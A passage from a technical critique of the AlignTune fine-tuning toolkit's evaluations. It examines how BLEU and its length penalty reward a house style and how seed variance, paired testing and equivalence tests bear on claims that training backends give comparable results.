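where $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ that of the reference. The first factor penalises responses that are shorter than the reference.

For a customer who wants to open an account, the reference answer begins "I'm here to assist you in opening your account". The fine-tuned model begins "I'm here to assist you with opening a new account", and two of the seven four-word sequences in that opening match the reference. GPT-5 begins "Absolutely—happy to help you open an account", which means the same but shares no four-word sequence with the reference. The references all come from one dataset with a recognisable style, and the fine-tuned model was trained on many examples of it. Reproducing that style raises the model's BLEU score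 whether or not its advice is good.

In another of the printed examples, a customer has no password and asks for help getting one. The reference directs the customer to "Forgot Password". The base model, before fine-tuning, does the same after explaining that it can't handle passwords itself. The fine-tuned model gives numbered steps in the style of the reference, but they lead the customer to "Create an Account" and probably don't solve the problem. One example can't show how common such errors are, and the paper prints only parts of the responses, but none of the reported metrics is designed to detect errors of this kind.

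The fine-tuned model also copies placeholders such as "{{Company URL}}" from its training data. These may be useful, since a bank's software could fill them in. They also increase the model's overlap with references that contain the same placeholders. A general model would not be expected to write them unless the prompt shows the format.

For wealth management, the prompt gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 two everyday banking examples, one about activating a credit card and one about finding the interest rate on a savings account. Their answers are short and have no numbered steps or placeholders. GPT-4o did better without the examples, with a BLEU score of 0.085 instead of 0.071. The comparison is between a model trained on the house style and models that had barely seen that style or had seen something else.

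The banking examples do show the house style, yet GPT-5's banking score was only a ninth of its wealth management score, and lower even than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's. Lyngkhoi and colleagues call this a "fundamental divergence in model capability" and blame GPT-5's chattiness. The length penalty may be a simpler explanation. In the printed replies, GPT-5 asks which password the customer means, or what type of account they want, before giving any steps. If such a reply is a third as long as the reference, the penalty alone multiplies its score by 0.14. In a real conversation, asking might well be the better response. The paper doesn't report response lengths, which would show how much of the drop the penalty explains.

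The claim about DPO is even weaker. Lyngkhoi and colleagues used DPO to improve tone, with GPT-5 choosing the better response in each pair. BERTScore rose by 0.0008, which they interpret as better adherence to a professional tone and greater accuracy, but three of the other measures fell slightly. A gain this small could easily be noise, and similarity to a reference is a poor test of tone. DPO may have helped in ways these metrics can't detect.

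The experiment does show that AlignTune can fine-tune a model with SFT and that the model learns to apply the dataset's style to new questions. The rise in BLEU from 0.03 to 0.27 is too large to dismiss as noise, and the second dataset gives almost the same result. This is useful for a company that needs every reply to follow a fixed format, and a model with 4 billion parameters is cheap to run.

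The claim of better financial advice needs a different test. Advisers could compare the responses without knowing which model wrote them, or mark whether each response contains the steps the customer needs. GPT-5 should receive several examples from the right dataset and a description of the required format. If it then matched the house style, the remaining differences would better reflect the quality of the advice.

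## Variation between runs and what a comparison of backends can show

Suppose a team trains the same model once with TRL and once with Unsloth, and the two resulting models score 71 and 69 per cent on a benchmark. The gap could come from the backends, the seeds of the two training runs, the choice of benchmark questions, or the responses the models happened to sample. To judge AlignTune's claim that its two backends give comparable results, readers need to know how much scores vary for reasons other than the backend.

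### The parts of a measured score

A measured score $s$ has four parts:

$$s = \mu + r + q + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score the method would reach over many training runs and an unlimited supply of similar questions. The other terms are deviations from $\mu$ due to the particular training run ($r$), questions ($q$) and responses ($e$). The terms $q$ and $e$ make up the evaluation noise. The true effect of changing the method is the change in $\mu$.

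If a team averages $R$ training runs, each tested on the same $N$ questions with $K$ responses per question, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar s) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{RNK}$$

The formula shows what each kind of extra work can reduce:

| Extra work | Training runs | Choice of questions | Sampled responses |
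|---|---|---|---|
| More test questions | no | yes | yes |
| More responses per question | no | no | yes |
| More training seeds | yes | no | yes |

With one right-or-wrong response per question and an accuracy of $p$, the two kinds of evaluation noise add up to a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

| Test | Accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
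| 100 questions | 70% | 4.6 points | ±9.0 |
| GSM8K, 1,319 questions | 70% | 1.3 points | ±2.5 |
| AIME, 30 questions | 50% | 9.1 points | ±17.9 |

Sampling more responses per question reduces the standard error only if the model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose one model always solves the same 15 of the 30 AIME problems and never solves the others, while another has a 50 per cent chance of solving each one. Both average 50 per cent. Going from one response per problem to 64 reduces the second model's standard error from 9.1 to 1.1 points. The first model's stays at 9.1, because repeating the same answers adds no information about how it would do on other problems.

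Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. Some papers report the standard deviation of scores across several reruns of an evaluation, which leaves out data noise because every rerun uses the same questions. Leaving it out is fine if only those questions matter, but most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability.

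### Testing both models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, and much of the question noise cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference then depends on how often the models disagree. If exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the questions, and their accuracies differ by $\Delta$, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{N}}$$

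If two unrelated models each have 70 per cent accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 42 per cent of questions. On GSM8K, that gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference in their accuracy. Two models trained from the same starting point might disagree on only 10 per cent of questions, which reduces the standard error to 0.9 points. A team can get this extra precision without adding test questions, as long as it saves each model's result for every question.

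HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50 per cent on it must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level, if the analysis ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging many responses to each question. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

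Wang also compares two training curves on SWE-bench Verified. Pairing by question put one model 1.7 standard errors ahead of the other, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased this to 3.5. That is strong evidence that one training run produced a better model. But each curve appears to come from a single run, so another seed could still reverse the order, and more testing of the two finished models cannot remove $r$ from the comparison.

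*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained each configuration once, with seed 42, and calculated intervals from paired results on individual questions. It warns that these intervals don't describe variation between training runs, a limit that papers rarely make clear.

### Three near-replicate runs in OpenThoughts-Agent

To measure variation between runs, a team has to repeat the training. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training models to use a terminal and repair software. All three runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same data. They differed in which training step the team saved, and one used a different learning rate. Their averages on the core benchmarks ranged from 20.2 to 21.8 per cent, with a standard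 deviation of 0.8 points.

If a new method has the same spread and a team trains each method three times, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.65 \text{ points}$$

With six runs, a 95 per cent test multiplies the standard error of the difference by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because the spread is also estimated from those runs. The observed difference must therefore be at least 1.8 points to be significant. If the true difference were 1.8 points, the test would detect it only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 2.5 points.

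These figures are rough. The table that accompanies the three runs gives different averages (21.7, 21.2 and 19.7), possibly because it uses a smaller subset of one benchmark. Their standard deviation is 1.1, which raises the threshold from 1.8 to 2.4 points. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true spread precisely. If the runs are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from 0.4 to 5.0.

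Much of the observed spread may come from evaluation noise rather than training. The standard errors in the table imply that this noise alone moves each three-benchmark average by about 0.9 points. When Raoof and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 on one with only 50 tasks. They conclude that most of the variation on individual benchmarks is evaluation noise.

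The different learning rate is harder to interpret because the paper says one run used 0.000005 instead of the default, but lists the same rate for the main run. The replicates cover only the stable part of training. Later in the main run, the reward collapsed from 0.51 to 0.14, and it is unclear whether a rerun would collapse at the same point.

A rough estimate of the spread helps interpret the paper's other results. Raoof and colleagues trained one model on each of eight data sources. If the standard deviation is 0.8, two single runs must differ by about 2.2 points to be distinguishable. The best source led the next by 4.3 points, which is probably a real advantage. The sources ranked third to seventh scored between 15.1 and 16.2, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

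### How much seeds matter in other studies

Several other recent studies repeated training with different seeds. *QLPO* (2026) and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did so for GRPO on mathematics problems, and *PRIOR* (2026) did so for GRPO on a model that also takes images as input. For SFT, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) did so with tests on factual questions, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) did so for models trained to reason in Greek.

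| Study | Training | Seeds | Mean score ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QLPO* | GRPO, 7B model | 3 | 68.7 ± 0.5 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO, 7B model | 3 | 58.9 ± 0.4 |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO after SFT on dataset "LF25" | 3 | 69.6 ± 0.2 |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO after SFT on dataset "High" | 3 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | plain SFT | 3 | 52.1 ± 0.1 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | two-stage SFT | 4 | 67.5 ± 1.6 |
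| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT in Greek | 3 | 73.8 ± 4.4 |

The Greek runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. All three models answered the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding, so the 7.7-point range came almost entirely from training. In the lowest-scoring run, 41 per cent of answers lacked the final line that the prompt required, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent several weeks building new datasets to improve this score before they tried changing only the seed. The differences they had been interpreting between datasets and recipes were all smaller than 7.7 points.

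The number of seeds a comparison needs grows with the square of the spread. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ takes about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method. Here $z_1$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5 per cent level, and $z_2$ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference or 1.28 for a 90 per cent chance. Using 90 per cent, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Verma reports a standard deviation of about 5 points and uses 80 per cent, which gives 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

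With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a hundredth as many seeds as with 5. A team therefore can't take the number of seeds from another paper without knowing whether its own training is equally stable. It also has to calculate the standard deviation across separate runs because, as Verma points out, the variation between checkpoints of one run doesn't show how much separate runs differ.

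Standard deviations from three runs can be misleading. In *PRIOR*, the measured standard deviation for models trained from "High" is nearly six times that for models trained from "LF25", but two sets of three runs with the same true spread would produce a ratio that large about 6 per cent of the time. In the two-stage SFT recipe, three seeds scored between 66.5 and 67.0, and seed 42 scored 69.9. A team that ran only seed 42, a common default, would have reported a score 2.4 points above the average of the four.

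The spread between runs also depends on which training stages the seed changes. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* repeats its later reinforcement learning stage with several seeds, always from the same SFT model, and states that the resulting spread doesn't cover the full pipeline. A different SFT seed could have raised or lowered the results of all those runs together.

Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise, as using the same questions does. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares GRPO with its own method, VEPO, using seeds 0, 1 and 2 for both. With a 1.5B model, VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than GRPO. The standard error of the average gain is 0.44 if the six runs are treated as unrelated and 0.10 if they are paired by seed. Runs with the same seed may share their order of prompts, which would partly explain the smaller error, but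 three pairs are too few to show that pairing by seed usually helps this much. The benefit will probably be smaller if two backends use the seed differently.

### What AlignTune's backend benchmark measured

Lyngkhoi and colleagues compared TRL and Unsloth in two experiments, one with DPO and one with GRPO:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | phi-2, 4-bit weights with LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LoRA |
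| Training data | first half of a preference dataset | 1,000 GSM8K problems |
| Length | 500 updates of 16 pairs | at most 200 updates |
| Seed | "Default" | 42 |
| Test data | last 5% of the same dataset | GSM8K test set |
| Metrics | reward margin, preference accuracy, win rate | accuracy |

With GRPO, Unsloth trained 1.28 times as fast as TRL. The paper describes the final metrics as similar across backends and concludes that researchers can choose a backend for its speed "without introducing confounding variance".

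The benchmark can't show whether one backend gives more variable results than the other. It presents results in charts, without a table of scores or intervals, and the listed seeds suggest one run per backend in each experiment. A single run gives no information about variance. If one in four Unsloth runs failed badly and TRL runs never did, comparing one run of each would miss the difference three times out of four. Failures that depend on the seed do happen, as in two of the four 1B runs in the TL;DR experiment.

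It is also unclear how many GSM8K problems were used. The appendix names the test set, but the paper's sample evaluation script uses only 100 problems. If both models score near 70 per cent and the analysis doesn't pair their answers, the 95 per cent interval for their difference is about ±3.5 points with the full set and ±12.7 with 100 problems. With 100 problems, the two backends could look comparable even if one had a bug as damaging as the one in DeepSpeed's offloading code.

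Almost any functioning version of DPO would increase the reward margin, which is the gap between the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, because DPO directly trains the model to widen it. If the reference policy is the original model, as is usual, the original model's margin is zero. An improvement over the original model therefore shows that training worked, but models trained with two different backends could reach similar margins and still write noticeably different responses. The win rate might reveal such a difference, but the paper doesn't explain who or what judged the responses.

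Lyngkhoi and colleagues evaluated the DPO models at temperature 0 to reduce random variation. This removes the noise from sampling responses, but not from the choice of test pairs or from training. Temperature does not affect the reward margin or preference accuracy, because the code computes both from existing responses.

The benchmark provides good evidence that AlignTune's interface works with both backends. DPO and GRPO ran through two libraries with the same settings, and the DPO models improved on their starting point in both libraries. The speed-up is also plausible, though Lyngkhoi and colleagues note that it depends on the GPU and its software. The test of AlignTune's isolation system has the same limits as the backend benchmark.

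### How to test whether two backends are equivalent

Failing to find a difference between two backends isn't evidence that they are equivalent, because a weak experiment can miss a real difference. With ten test questions, almost any two backends would look comparable. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes inferring equivalence from a nonsignificant result as a common mistake, and recommends a procedure called two one-sided tests, which requires the data to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Under this procedure, noise makes equivalence harder to claim.

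No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, so researchers have to decide which differences are too small to matter. In the article's example, patients rate their back pain on a 100-millimetre scale. They say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their rating changes by about 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat smaller differences as unimportant.

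Let $D$ be the true difference in average score between two backends, and let $\delta$ be the margin, the smallest difference that matters. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the procedure, which tests the assumptions that $D$ is above $+\delta$ and that $D$ is below $-\delta$. If the data reject both at the 5 per cent level, the backends count as equivalent within that margin. In practice, this means checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for $D$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

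In *QLPO*, for example, GRPO scored 68.7 ± 0.5 over three seeds, and the new method, which aims to shorten responses, scored 69.0 ± 0.4. The paper describes the difference as small relative to the variation between seeds. The 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to +1.1 points, so the two methods are equivalent in accuracy within a margin of 1.5 points, but the result is undecided for a margin of 1 point.

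Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because someone who sees the interval first can always pick a margin just wide enough to include it. For AlignTune, a margin of 1 point seems reasonable. Lyngkhoi and colleagues want researchers to be able to attribute differences in performance to algorithms, and the reported gains from new algorithms are often two or three points. A backend difference of 2 points would be as large as many of those gains.

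A convincing version of the GRPO benchmark would then work as follows:

1. Before training, publish the margin, the metric, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Train with each backend on all of the seeds, with every run in a new process and the same package versions wherever possible.
3. Test every model on all 1,319 GSM8K problems with the same evaluation code, and save each answer.
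4. Count failed runs and report them alongside the average scores.
5. Calculate the 90 per cent interval from the variation between runs, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

The number of seeds this takes depends on the spread between runs, including evaluation noise. If the two backends really have the same average, an 80 per cent chance of showing it requires approximately this many runs with each:

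| Standard deviation between runs | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 points (OpenThoughts-Agent) | 12 | 4 |
| 4.4 points (Greek SFT) | 330 | 84 |

A team could first train models with a few seeds on each backend to estimate the spread, although an estimate from three runs may be far off. If the spread were near 0.8 points, the experiment would take 24 training runs. Each run would make at most 200 updates to a LoRA adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model, so a company that develops a training toolkit could probably afford all 24. If the spread were 4.4 points, the experiment would take hundreds of runs, and finding out why some seeds fail would be a better use of the computing time.
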